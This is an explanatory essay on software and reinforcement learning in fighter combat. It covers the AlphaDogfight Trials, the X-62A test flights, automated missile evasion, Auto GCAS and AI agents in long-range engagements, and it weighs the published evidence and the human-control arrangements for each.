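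Another officer, Michael Kreuzer, conceded more to Byrnes than Jinnette had. In *Nightfall and the Cloud* (2015), he agreed that the basics of air combat are largely algorithmic. If a future war resembled what programmers expected, he thought, software could perhaps carry out the standard manoeuvres much as a junior pilot would. He worried about a war that didn't, because software works within assumptions people make beforehand, whereas a pilot can use information nobody thought to include.

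Part of Kreuzer's argument is out of date, because he pictured a computer choosing from a large set of programmed options, and reinforcement learning doesn't work that way. But his worry about assumptions still applies to the simulator where the software trains.

By 2025 Byrnes seems to have joined the sceptics. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and colleagues, argues that machines have yet to show they can make sense of a real air battle, and its four authors include a Lieutenant Colonel Michael W. Byrnes. He is almost certainly the same officer, although his short biography there doesn't mention "Nightfall". The name and middle initial match, and a captain could plausibly become a lieutenant colonel in 11 years. Both the captain and the lieutenant colonel also served in the drone force at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The captain was in a squadron there before he became an instructor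 elsewhere. The lieutenant colonel commands a support squadron in a group that also has four attack squadrons, according to Nuzzi (2025), in *732nd Operations Group Change of Command Ceremony*, and at least one of those flies the MQ-9.

The main change between the two texts is in the third premise. In 2014 Byrnes treated making sense of the situation as one more calculation, which a machine with enough sensors and processors would do better than a person. In 2025 he and his co-authors treated it as an unsolved problem, which the best-known dogfighting tests had avoided by giving the software the enemy's position. They didn't dispute that computers react faster than people.

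A newer test addresses a small part of that criticism. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, in which software flew the X-62, a modified F-16 the Air Force uses for research, against a T-38 jet. The software used live infrared readings instead of simulated ones, and the sensor was an operational model, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This is good evidence that software can use a real sensor to steer towards a real aircraft, but little evidence that it can tell friend from enemy, because everyone involved already knew what the T-38 was.

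### Would crewed fighters lose?

If all three premises were true, a machine would have the advantage in a duel, but it would have to win many duels in a row to destroy a fleet. With 300 rounds and two for each target, FQ-X could in principle shoot down 150 aircraft. But if it won 95% of its fights, it would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of winning 20 in a row. To have an even chance of winning 100 in a row, it would need to win about 99.3% of its fights. Byrnes could fairly answer that FQ-X wouldn't fight alone and that the other machines would learn from each loss, but the claim would then be about a fleet of machines rather than one.

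The price of a fleet also matters, and the $20 for two cannon rounds is probably the least important number in the comparison. Kreuzer expected advanced uncrewed fighters to be only some percentage cheaper than the latest crewed ones, if at all, because they would need many of the same systems.

An enemy might prefer to attack the software. Byrnes thought that design faults were a more likely problem than hacking, and that a hacker can get in only if the defender has made a mistake in designing or using the system. He therefore wanted thorough testing and security reviews at every stage. This is sensible, but if every FQ-X runs the same software, they all share any mistake the testers missed, and the copying that spreads useful lessons through the fleet would also spread faults.

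Byrnes was especially critical of the idea that uncrewed aircraft should serve as wingmen to a central crewed fighter. He thought its supporters had failed to consider the enemy's moves, since an enemy machine might shoot down the crewed fighter. Wood and colleagues found, however, that most uncrewed combat aircraft now in development are meant to work under a human pilot's direction. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) presents the same arrangement as the likely future.

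These facts show what air forces want to buy, but not who would win the duel. War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* raises a different objection, that human against machine is the wrong comparison because the best force will combine automation with human decisions. That may well be the right way to organise one's own side, but the objection only partly answers Byrnes, because the combined force still has to survive if the enemy sends something like FQ-X.

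### Five phases, five degrees of freedom

Byrnes was confident in machines but still kept people in his proposal. He thought that if FQ-X did what its operator intended, responsibility would run from the operator up the chain of command. If it killed someone the operator never meant to harm, assigning blame would be much harder. He compared this to 1994, when American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. The failures involved several crews and their procedures, and nobody went to prison.

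Keeping a person in contact with the aircraft is tactically risky because radio transmissions can reveal its position. As a compromise, Byrnes split the engagement into five phases, a scheme he took from research on how wolves hunt, and gave the machine a different degree of autonomy in each. FQ-X would stay silent for as much of the fight as possible and contact its operator when the moral question mattered more than the risk of detection.

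He named the phases but left the settings open. One possible version would be:

| Phase | What FQ-X does | What the operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Looks for aircraft in an assigned area | Sets the area and the rules beforehand |
| Stalking | Follows a contact without revealing itself | Leaves it alone, with the radio link off |
| Closure | Moves in towards the target | Checks the identification and approves the approach |
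| Capture | Manoeuvres into a firing position | Leaves it alone, because the windows are too short |
| Kill | Fires | Gives consent, or has already given it for this target |

The last row is the difficult one because a decision to kill seems to need a person's judgement most, but in a gun fight the chance to shoot may last about a second. The operator would therefore have to consent earlier, probably during closure, when there is still time to deliberate. After that, the target might surrender or another aircraft might cross in front of it, so FQ-X would need either a rule for when the consent lapses or enough understanding to notice such changes.

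Byrnes pointed out that armed forces already vary how much freedom they give human pilots. Controllers on the ground call in air strikes under three types of control, each with a different limit on what the pilot may do alone. He also suggested a simpler rule: FQ-X could fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but would need an operator's consent to kill a person. That would save time against other drones, provided FQ-X could tell whether anyone was aboard.

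## Close-range dogfights and last-second defence

Dogfighting is a good problem for reinforcement learning. Pilots have seconds or less to make each decision, so quick reactions matter a lot. Engineers understand F-16 flight well enough to simulate it, and the result is easy to score by whether one aircraft gets its gun on the other. Software can also learn before the fight ends, because every movement of the controls improves or worsens the angle to the opponent.

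Evading a missile and avoiding the ground share most of these features. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Tim Grayson of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". In a closed world, the rules cover everything that matters, which is true of a simulated dogfight but only partly true of a real one.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

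DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turns and climbs that pilots use to get behind each other. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest. The eight competitors were Aurora, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

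Each fight was between two F-16s simulated with JSBSim, an open-source flight model. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to fly at all. By January 2020 some were making what looked to pilots like proper manoeuvres. The final took place online over three days in August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's own agents, then one another, and the champion faced a human pilot.

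An aircraft did damage, without firing simulated bullets, whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree-wide cone extending from its nose. The cone was about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, the latter roughly an F-16's wingspan. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500, which gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. A fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

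### How to train a dogfighting agent

Lockheed Martin's agent came second. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how they trained it. At first, the agent did damage too rarely to learn from it, because a program that moves the controls at random almost never gets its narrow firing cone onto another aircraft. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for things that pilots know lead to a shot.

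One of these rewards used two angles. The first is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The second is how far the agent is from the opponent's tail, with 0 degrees directly behind it and 180 degrees directly in front. If *t* and *a* are these angles divided by 180, the reward is:

(*t* − 2) × *S* − *t* + 1

*S* is a smooth switch that depends on *a* and is almost 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and almost 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the formula reduces to 1 − *t*, so the agent earns the full point by pointing directly at its target. In front, the formula reduces to −1 wherever the agent is pointing. An agent trained on this reward will try to get behind its opponent and avoid meeting it nose to nose, much as a pilot would.

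Pope and colleagues trained one program with this position reward, rewards for hitting the opponent, and penalties for being hit or flying too low. They trained two more without the position reward. These learned to point at the opponent from any direction, so they also attacked head-on. One took more risks to get close, damaging shots, while the other treated shots at all distances about equally.

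The training method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of neural network. The "actor" moves the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from each movement, and training adjusts the actor towards movements with higher estimates. The method maximises the total of *r* + α*H* over a fight, where *r* is the reward, *H* measures how varied the actor's choices are and α sets the weight given to variety. The bonus for variety keeps the actor from settling on the first tactic that works.

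A fourth program then learned to choose, ten times a second, which of the other three should fly. In 100 practice fights against each, the combined version that Lockheed entered beat the risk-taking program 65 to 16 and the cautious one 62 to 26, with the rest drawn.

The agents first trained against easy, scripted aircraft. Once they were winning more than half their fights, they faced harder opponents, including earlier versions of themselves. After that, they most often fought the opponents that gave them the most trouble. Each flying program took up to a month to train, and the program that chose between them took up to another week.

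The team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The two chips' results differed by about one part in a million, and at 50 decisions a second the differences added up. Rounding the numbers solved the problem. This matters for certifying such software, because testers would normally expect the same program to do the same thing in the same situation.

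### Why the most aggressive agent won

Heron Systems, a small company with little history of defence work, won the contest with an agent called Falco. Aviation Week reports that Falco trained for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents. Heron had Falco adjust the controls only about ten times a second, because its developers thought smoother flying would keep the gun on target for longer.

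In the final, Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16 to 4. Lockheed's agent had the target in its cone 7% more often, but usually from further away. It tended to break off head-on attacks inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect this was an unintended result of training. They had made the practice aircraft ten times harder to destroy to give the agents more shooting practice, and this probably trained their agent for a long fight.

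Under the scoring formula, if two aircraft approach each other at a steady speed and one holds perfect aim from 3,000 to 500 feet, it does 75% of its damage in the second half of that distance. Breaking off at 800 feet, for example, gives up about 23% of the total. Falco was very good at the part of the fight that the rules rewarded most, but it wasn't clearly the better all-round dogfighter, because Lockheed's agent could usually gain the better position when it survived the first pass.

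### Five fights against a pilot

On 20 August 2020 Heron's agent, Falco, fought an F-16 pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 flying hours and had graduated from the Air Force's demanding course for weapons instructors. Falco won 5–0 in about ten minutes. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the course, which makes it less likely that Heron had just happened on one lucky design.

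Falco's first four wins came quickly, around the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible plan, since earlier versions of Heron's agent had hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had since trained that fault out. The rules barred the agents from learning during the event. Banger could learn from one fight to the next, but he had only five fights in which to do so.

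Falco won mainly with a head-on gun attack that pilots avoid. Air Force training rules require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid firing guns when nearly nose to nose. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Both sides regularly broke the rules in the simulator, but Banger said years of following them had made him uncomfortable with such attacks, and the AI exploited this.

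Falco's tactic would be dangerous in a real war because a fighter has to miss the other aircraft, or its wreckage, after firing. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, it would cover the last 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds. One could still argue that people wrongly neglect the tactic, since a pilot in a real war wouldn't have to obey training rules, and Banger himself said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. An air force might accept the risk with a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but probably not with a pilot aboard.

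### What perfect information was worth

The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. This is a large advantage when the gun cone is so narrow. An agent that aimed perfectly but misjudged the direction to its opponent by slightly more than 1 degree would miss the centre of the target.

Browne and colleagues slightly overstated the difference when they wrote, as part of their case against rapid automation, that the human had no such advantages. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset whose displays DeMay and colleagues designed to match the agent's information as closely as they could. It showed distance and closing speed, pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view and flashed red when he was under fire. But Banger still had to look at the displays and interpret them, while the agent received the numbers directly. The simulator also spared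 him the forces of hard turns, which would have tired him in a real cockpit.

The other big simplification was leaving out missiles, which researchers still do. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams of simulated fighters with the same flight model, but excludes missiles because they could defeat the purpose of a close fight. This is reasonable for studying manoeuvre, but it makes a high score weak evidence of performance in a modern dogfight, where a short-range missile might end the fight before anyone gets into gun range.

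### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then put dogfighting agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research, under the Air Combat Evolution programme. In December 2022 the agents flew the real jet against simulated opponents. They practised dogfights, while agents from another Air Force programme practised long-range engagements, according to The Aviationist (2026).

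The agents worked in a kind of sandbox on the aircraft's computers, sending commands as if to a simulated X-62A while separate code limited what the jet could do. These limits, which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* calls "safety trips", kept the aircraft within its permitted range of manoeuvres and helped it avoid collisions with the ground or other aircraft. Safety pilots were also aboard.

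In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16. The fights took place over two weeks and sometimes began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, Defense News reported. The AI agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally made nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights.

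This is good evidence that engineers can test learned software safely at close quarters, which was the programme's main aim. But the flights didn't test the tactic that had beaten Banger. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring rules, an aircraft that ended a head-on pass at 2,000 feet would do only 16% of the damage it could do by continuing to 500 feet, so agents that follow safety rules have to fight differently.

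The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That speed is impressive, but because the software kept changing, the 21 flights can't be combined into a safety record for any one version. Colonel James Valpiani, who then ran the Test Pilot School, said that neither the armed forces nor civil aviation had a way to certify machine-learning software for flight-critical systems.

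### A score that nobody published

The Air Force and DARPA never said who won the September 2023 dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials cited national security, and that the programme's manager said asking who won missed much of what they had tested. He had a point, because the team was trying out many agents in different situations. But withholding the results leaves outsiders unable to say how good the software was.

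The closest thing to a result came from another flight, in May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A as it fought an F-16. The two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PHOTOS*. Afterwards Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. He thought the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot but wasn't quite ready for use.

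Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* reports that Kendall saw three versions of the software in about 10 to 12 situations. Even if those had been 12 identical fights that split 6–6, the software's true chance of winning could plausibly have been anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Differences between the versions and starting positions make the estimate even less certain. "Roughly an even fight" is a well-placed observer's impression, and probably an honest one, since Kendall supported the programme and could have claimed a victory for the software.

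Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, has made the much bolder claim that its fighter software wins 99.9% of its engagements, as co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone. That rate is hard to reconcile with an even fight unless most of those engagements were simulated.

### The data link and the corrected press release

Browne and colleagues had a more basic objection to the X-62A flights. The software could dogfight only while the other aircraft sent it an uninterrupted, high-quality feed of information, which an enemy wouldn't do. They argued that the flights therefore tested the geometry of manoeuvring but not the ability to find and follow an opponent, which is also a problem in the rest of air combat.

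Browne and colleagues also found that the Air Force had exaggerated how much of Kendall's flight the software flew. Its press release claimed that he and the safety pilot had left the controls untouched throughout. In fact the software flew only certain parts of the flight. It couldn't take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight, end it safely or land. The Air Force corrected the release when Browne and colleagues asked about this, but a copy on another U.S. Air Force website still includes the claim. Kendall's own account supports their finding. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) reports that he said in a talk at an AI conference that he had started the software with a button on his stick.

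The objection about the data link seems right, and others in the field shared it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A work lacked real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The flights were still more than a stunt, because controlling a real fighter through violent manoeuvres close to another is difficult even with perfect information, and before 2022 nobody had shown that learned software could do it.

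The X-62A's April 2026 intercepts, flown with the jet's own infrared sensor, removed part of the problem. Lockheed Martin says fitting and ground-testing the AI agents took three months. But an intercept ends at about the point where a dogfight begins, and once the two aircraft start to turn, the opponent may spend much of its time above or behind the jet, where a sensor pod mounted underneath can't detect it.

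### Ordinary F-16s in 2026

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, so the Air Force has also converted several ordinary F-16s under a project called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled one of them in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays aboard to monitor the agent and can change between human and AI control with a switch, an arrangement DARPA calls "human on the loop".

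Having several converted jets matters mostly for the pace of testing. Engineers can try agents in formations, and an ordinary F-16 is closer to what squadrons fly. But DARPA's announcement doesn't mention a dogfight or a score, and the next stage will concentrate on fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. Kendall had already said in 2024 that uncrewed wingmen could fight at close range but were better suited to longer-range attacks. Dogfighting helped engineers learn how to test the software, even if the software ends up doing little of it.

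### Evading a missile

A pilot under missile attack has even less time than one in a dogfight. Suppose he has two seconds to move out of the missile's path. With constant sideways acceleration, the distance he moves is proportional to the square of the time, so if he reacts a quarter of a second late, he moves only (1.75 ÷ 2)², or about 77%, as far. The timing is harder still against a real missile, which turns to follow him and has time to correct if he manoeuvres too early.

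In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents for this task in a project called Have Remy, named after the rat in *Ratatouille* who steers a cook by pulling his hair. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes how, after a simulated warning of a missile fired from the ground, the aircraft evaded without any action by the pilot. The article also says that the software detected the missile, but the missile was simulated, so there was no physical object to detect.

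Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, a technique engineers call domain randomisation. Aerospace America explains that an agent that practises with only one exact model of an aircraft and a missile may learn tricks that depend on errors in the model. Changing the conditions forces it to find manoeuvres that work in many of them, and with luck the real world will fall within that range. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training ran to billions of simulated missions.

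The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the X-62A for about six flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off themselves, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control and set up the next attempt. Lockheed counted more than 100 test points in all.

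Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. But when one agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was in the front seat on one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating". An uncrewed aircraft could do this repeatedly, but a pilot might be looking over his shoulder or reaching for a switch when it happened, and would still have to fight afterwards.

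The testers wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and they agreed that it did. They didn't set out to measure how many missiles the agents could beat, and in some scenarios escape was impossible, so the flights can't show whether an agent evades better than a pilot. It would be fairly easy to compare them in a simulator by giving both the same warnings and missiles.

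The Aviationist points out that a full defence also includes flares, chaff and jamming. Somebody also has to decide whether to believe the warning. If it is false, an automatic manoeuvre wastes speed and height and may force the pilot to stop guiding his own missile. A reasonable compromise would be to let the pilot switch on automatic evasion before entering a dangerous area, so that he makes the judgement while he still has time.

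### Avoiding the ground

Air forces already trust one piece of software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to take control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares Have Remy to Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS follows fixed rules and was not trained with reinforcement learning, but it has been in everyday service for years, unlike the Have Remy agents.

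The system runs in the background throughout the flight. It uses the aircraft's position, movement and manoeuvrability, along with a stored terrain map, to keep calculating whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground ahead. As the margin runs out, it prompts the pilot to act. If he doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands control back. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* outlines this sequence. The pilot can override the system at any point.

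Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up uses another 140 metres, the recovery needs 240 metres. With a 60-metre safety margin, the system would act at 300 metres. If it acted at 600 metres, it would take over three seconds earlier, when many pilots diving on a target would still be in full control and planning to pull up themselves.

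The designers settled this conflict by ranking their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because good pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it can't protect them when it is off. The system acts at the last moment, so it almost never overrules a pilot who was going to recover anyway.

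The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which implies at least 15 pilots. One of those saved was an F-22 pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Another, from an allied air force, had passed out in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s over the fleet's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk, and it has already nearly reached that figure.

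The potential benefit is larger than those numbers indicate. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a companion system that prevents collisions between aircraft, which would be especially useful in practice dogfights.

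Automatic missile evasion will struggle to copy the best feature of Auto GCAS, leaving the decision to the pilot until the last safe moment. Software can calculate that moment for a ground collision because the terrain is fixed and mapped. But a missile keeps turning, and the target aircraft may not have identified its type or even detected it.

Auto GCAS also had a long time to mature. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research, and flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, five years before it entered service. But the system is only a backup, Valpiani said in remarks that Defense News reported, and pilots still have to watch the ground.

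## Long-range combat with missiles

Combat beyond visual range lacks most of the features that make dogfighting easy to learn. The pilot often doesn't know exactly where the enemy is, waits most of a minute to find out whether a shot worked, and can only guess what the enemy intends. Saab, the maker of the Gripen, calls it "like playing chess in a supersonic with advanced missiles" (TWZ, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025), although chess players can see all the pieces.

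### Why the problem is different

A track is the computer's running estimate of where another aircraft is and where it is going. Fighter radars distinguish an aircraft from the ground by the aircraft's speed towards or away from the radar, so one flying across the radar's line of sight can disappear from the display. If an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second disappears for 10 seconds, it could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 28 square kilometres.

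Missiles also take a long time to arrive. The hypothetical 900-metre-per-second missile, fired from 50 kilometres at a target approaching at 300 metres per second, takes about 42 seconds to reach it. This delay is a problem for reinforcement learning, because dozens of other choices follow a launch before the missile hits or misses, and training has to determine which of them affected the result.

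During those 42 seconds the pilot has to choose between supporting his missile and protecting himself. Suppose the missile's own radar takes over 14 kilometres from the target. Until that point the missile needs updates, which means for (50 − 14) ÷ 1.2, or 30 seconds. If the pilot flies straight ahead for that long, the two aircraft get 18 kilometres closer. An enemy who fired the same type of missile at the same moment has been guiding it towards him all that time.

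He could turn away after 15 seconds instead, but the missile would then rely on a prediction. If the target turned sideways at that moment, it would end up about 4.5 kilometres to one side of the predicted spot and 4.5 kilometres further away. That would put it roughly 14 degrees off the missile's nose when its radar switched on, and a radar that searched only 10 degrees to either side would miss the target. Pilots often compromise by turning partly away and keeping the enemy at the edge of their own radar's view. A 50-degree turn slows the pilot's approach to the enemy from 300 to about 190 metres per second.

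At long range, the enemy's intentions are also unknown. A pilot about to attack and one about to go home can fly identical paths for minutes, whereas in a dogfight both pilots are obviously trying to shoot each other down.

### When to launch

Suppose a pilot is watching an enemy fighter approach and can fire at 60 kilometres or wait until 50 or 40. The probabilities here are invented. Waiting raises the chance of a hit from 30% at 60 kilometres to 45% at 50 and 65% at 40, because the missile arrives with more speed left. But the enemy may fire first, in which case the pilot has to turn away without shooting and has a 40% chance of losing his aircraft.

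The chance that the enemy fires first depends on whether he is aggressive and has come to attack, or cautious and would rather avoid a fight. A simple score for each option is the chance of hitting the enemy minus the chance of losing one's own aircraft. For example, waiting until 50 kilometres against the aggressive enemy scores 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.20.

| Launch range | Chance of a hit | Aggressive enemy fires first | Score | Cautious enemy fires first | Score |
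|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 50 km | 45% | 30% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 40 km | 65% | 60% | 0.02 | 10% | 0.55 |

With the same missile, the pilot should fire immediately at the aggressive enemy but wait until 40 kilometres for the cautious one. When he can't tell which he is facing, he should wait until 40 kilometres if he puts the chance of an aggressive enemy below about 44%, fire at 50 kilometres if he puts it between about 44% and 51%, and fire immediately if he puts it higher.

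The score also contains a value judgement. If the pilot's commander considers losing an aircraft twice as bad as shooting one down is good, the pilot should fire immediately whenever the chance that the enemy is aggressive is above about 28%.

The example leaves out what happens after launch, when a surviving enemy may shoot back. It also ignores any value a miss might have. A missile fired from 60 kilometres that misses might still make the enemy turn round, which would be a success if the pilot's job was to protect a radar aircraft behind him, but a waste of a missile if his job was to destroy enemy fighters.

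### Centaur's flights in the Gripen E

In the best-documented test of software in this kind of fight, Saab installed Helsing's Centaur in a Gripen E and flew it three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project. Saab (2025) reported that, with a pilot aboard, Centaur flew complex manoeuvres by itself and "cued the pilot to fire". The software therefore controlled the aircraft's path and advised on the shot, but left the pilot to fire the missiles, which were simulated.

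On the third flight, the opponent was a real aircraft, a crewed Gripen D. TWZ reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied targeting data, and that both fighters also received data from a radar aircraft. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. In some runs they switched off the command-and-control data to see how well Centaur performed without it.

This was a harder test of perception than the X-62A's dogfights in 2023, in which the other aircraft transmitted its position to the software. The runs without outside data are the most relevant to war, since an enemy could jam the link that carries it. But Saab's account doesn't include Centaur's results in those runs, or a score for any of the engagements.

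Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, said the pilot would remain the aircraft's commander and that an agent like this would free much of the pilot's "brain power" for other things. That is plausible for manoeuvring but less clear for the firing cue, which combines an estimate of what the missile can do with an assumption about what the enemy will do. A pilot who wants to check that assumption has to think through much of the launch decision again.

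Broader claims about such software are hard to assess without a score. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would still beat a fighter with AI support. He may be right, but Saab has a commercial interest, since it sells the Gripen and held a 5% stake in Helsing. The companies were considering a larger contest between two Gripens with AI and two without, but it would take place in a simulator.

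Saab has since flown its own software. It announced a family of in-house agents on 3 November 2026 (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one of them controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. The company wants such agents to help pilots with tactical decisions or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters (Sällström, 2026, *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*). It is unclear whether the opponents were real, and no score appears to be public. Saab is aiming for possible operational use within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. That would be quick, though Saab and its customers presumably know more about the results than they have published.

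### DARPA's programme and flights with several aircraft

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI as routine and long-range combat as the next step. DARPA's programme for this step, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the converted VENOM F-16s to develop software for long-range fights involving several aircraft, and later to let pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

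When DARPA (2026) announced the VENOM flights in July, James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* gives a timescale of 12 to 24 months for the move from single aircraft to several.

The X-62A's April 2026 intercepts tested one part of a long-range fight. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they relied on an infrared sensor called the Legion Pod. Such a sensor measures a target's direction well, but a single one can't measure distance directly. An aircraft can steer towards a target without a good distance estimate, but deciding when to fire is much harder without one.

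Tests with several uncrewed aircraft have so far relied more on simulation. In December 2025 the US Navy used Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly two BQM-177As, jet-powered drones normally used as practice targets. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), a virtual F/A-18 fighter ordered them to defend patrol areas off California against two simulated aircraft. Shield AI (2026) says the drones coordinated their movements as the intruders approached. The drones couldn't have found these simulated intruders with their own sensors.

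A Navy official called this the first fully autonomous flight on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". She meant the drone's distance from its operator, which readers could easily confuse with its distance from the enemy.

Hivemind first flew an Air Force CCA prototype, a single YFQ-44A, in a test that Shield AI announced in February 2026 (*Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft*). Several CCAs later tried out long-range tactics together in the flight that Stassis reported. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) gives the date of that flight as 26 October. As with Saab's recent flights, it is unclear whether the CCAs faced a real opponent, and no score appears to be public.

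| Test | Opponent | Source of target data | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur in a Gripen E, June 2025 | Real, crewed Gripen D | Own sensors and a radar aircraft | No score |
| Two Navy drones, December 2025 | Two simulated aircraft | Simulation | No score |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Real T-38, no fight | Own infrared pod | 27 intercepts |
| Several CCAs, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No score apparent |
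| Saab's own agent, announced November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No score apparent |

### How software estimates the chance of a hit

A pilot deciding when to launch needs an estimate like the 30%, 45% and 65% in the earlier example. Engineers have traditionally given pilots a few distances instead. The maximum range applies to a target that doesn't react to the launch. Within the shorter no-escape range, the target probably can't escape just by turning and flying away. The minimum range is the closest distance at which the missile's fuze can arm. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poker* that these limits give little help in choosing when to launch between the extremes.

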